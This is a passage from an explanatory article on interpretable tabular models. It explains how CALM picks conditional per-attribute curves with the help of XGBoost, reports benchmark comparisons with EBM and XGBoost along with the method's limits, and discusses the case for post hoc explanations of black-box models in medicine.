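as in a GAM, except that the values of the *other* attributes decide which version of each curve applies. At 8 in the morning, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Moving from 8 to 10 lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day in the data and raises it by 134 on every day off.

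To find the conditions, CALM's training program first fits a black box, XGBoost by default. It takes many rows, varies one attribute in each and records how the black box's prediction changes. If the attribute doesn't interact with any other, all the rows give curves of the same shape. If the shapes differ, the program looks for a condition on another attribute that splits the rows into two groups with more similar curves. By default it can split each group once more, which allows up to four curves per attribute. It keeps a set of conditions only if they explain at least another 1 percent of the variance of the black box's predictions. It then fits all the curves to the real targets, so the black box is used only to choose the structure, much as TabDistill uses a foundation model to select pairs.

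When an attribute's curve depends on the answers to two questions about other attributes, the model can represent third-order interactions, which no GA²M can. In one simulation, the curve for x₃ depended on the signs of x₁ and x₂. CALM explained 99 percent of the variance, a GA²M 71 percent and a GAM 48 percent. The next table gives the RMSE on five of the 14 real regression data sets in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*.

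| Data set | EBM, curves only | CALM | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Parkinson's motor score | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 1.44 |
| Airfoil noise | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| California house prices | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Power plant output | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.39 | 3.09 |

CALM was clearly less accurate than XGBoost on 11 of the 14 regression data sets and four of the ten classification data sets. Where XGBoost beat the GAM, CALM closed a median of 37 percent of the gap in regression and 31 percent in classification. With three questions instead of two, the medians rose to 49 and 41 percent, but each attribute could then have up to eight curves. On the power plant data, CALM kept no conditions and so was the same as a GAM.

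The comparison with the GA²M unfairly favors CALM. The EBM for bicycle rentals had ten surfaces, whereas InterpretML's current default would allow all 55. XGBoost also ran on fixed settings, so a tuned black box might be further ahead.

CALM's curves make up the whole model, but an attribute's own curve doesn't always show the full effect of changing it. In the bicycle model, temperature and year have different curves before and after 6.30 in the morning, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 changes which of their curves apply. The plot for the hour marks this point with a dotted line and an arrow. Crossing the line adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the change shown by the hour's own curve, depending on the rest of the row. A reader can tell that the jump is upwards but needs the other plots to find its size. Such jumps become more common as the model gains conditions, and some will approximate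 changes that are really gradual.

The conditions also depend on the sample. When the developers refitted CALM on five overlapping parts of each data set, all five fits had the same conditions for 71 percent of the attributes. That figure overstates how stable the conditions are, because an attribute with a single curve in every fit counts as agreement, and the program never considers conditions for about half of the attributes in any fit. If two columns are strongly correlated, CALM may attach a condition to either one.

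It is harder to measure what CALM leaves out than what a functional ANOVA leaves out. The training program calculates how much of the black box's variance CALM's conditional curves reproduce, but only on the training rows. The difference in test error between CALM and XGBoost is a better guide, although it also reflects differences between the two models other than missing interactions. Neither figure can reveal an interaction that XGBoost also missed.

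### The case for keeping the black box

Rudin objected that a perfectly faithful post hoc explanation could replace the black box. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that such explanations are only approximations but argues that they can still be useful. Doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment, yet their colleagues rely on them. Scientists also learn from idealised models that they know to be false. On this view, an explanation should be judged by whether it helps someone predict what the system will do and notice its errors.

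In a study by Senoner and others, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its output. They were more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But Hatherley and colleagues also report studies in which explanations made decisions worse or made people defer more to the machine. One method produced reassuring explanations even for untrained networks. The lung study used images, so it is weak evidence about whether curves and surfaces would help someone reading a table.

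For tabular data, the defenders could make a stronger argument by measuring how much of the model an explanation leaves out. When MJBoost predicted computer game frame rates, the terms involving three or more features accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance, but deleting them made the error about 21 times as large. An analyst could therefore keep the full model for prediction, plot its single-feature curves and pairwise surfaces, and report that they account for more than 99 percent of the variance. Rudin's objection has much less force here because the explanation is nearly complete.

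The weakness of this argument is that the coverage is an average. A remainder of 1 percent of the variance could mean a discrepancy of a tenth of a standard deviation in every row, or one of more than three standard deviations in one row out of 1,000 and none in the rest. If the rows are patients, the second possibility is much more worrying. The analyst can partly address this by showing the remainder for each case, which is the prediction minus the sum of the plotted parts. A doctor would then know when the plots fail to account for a patient's score, though not why.

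Repairing the model is also harder. An analyst who found the asthma effect in a network could subtract the asthma curve and the surfaces that involve asthma from every prediction. But any higher-order interaction between asthma and other attributes would stay in the remainder and continue to affect patients, and no plot would show it.
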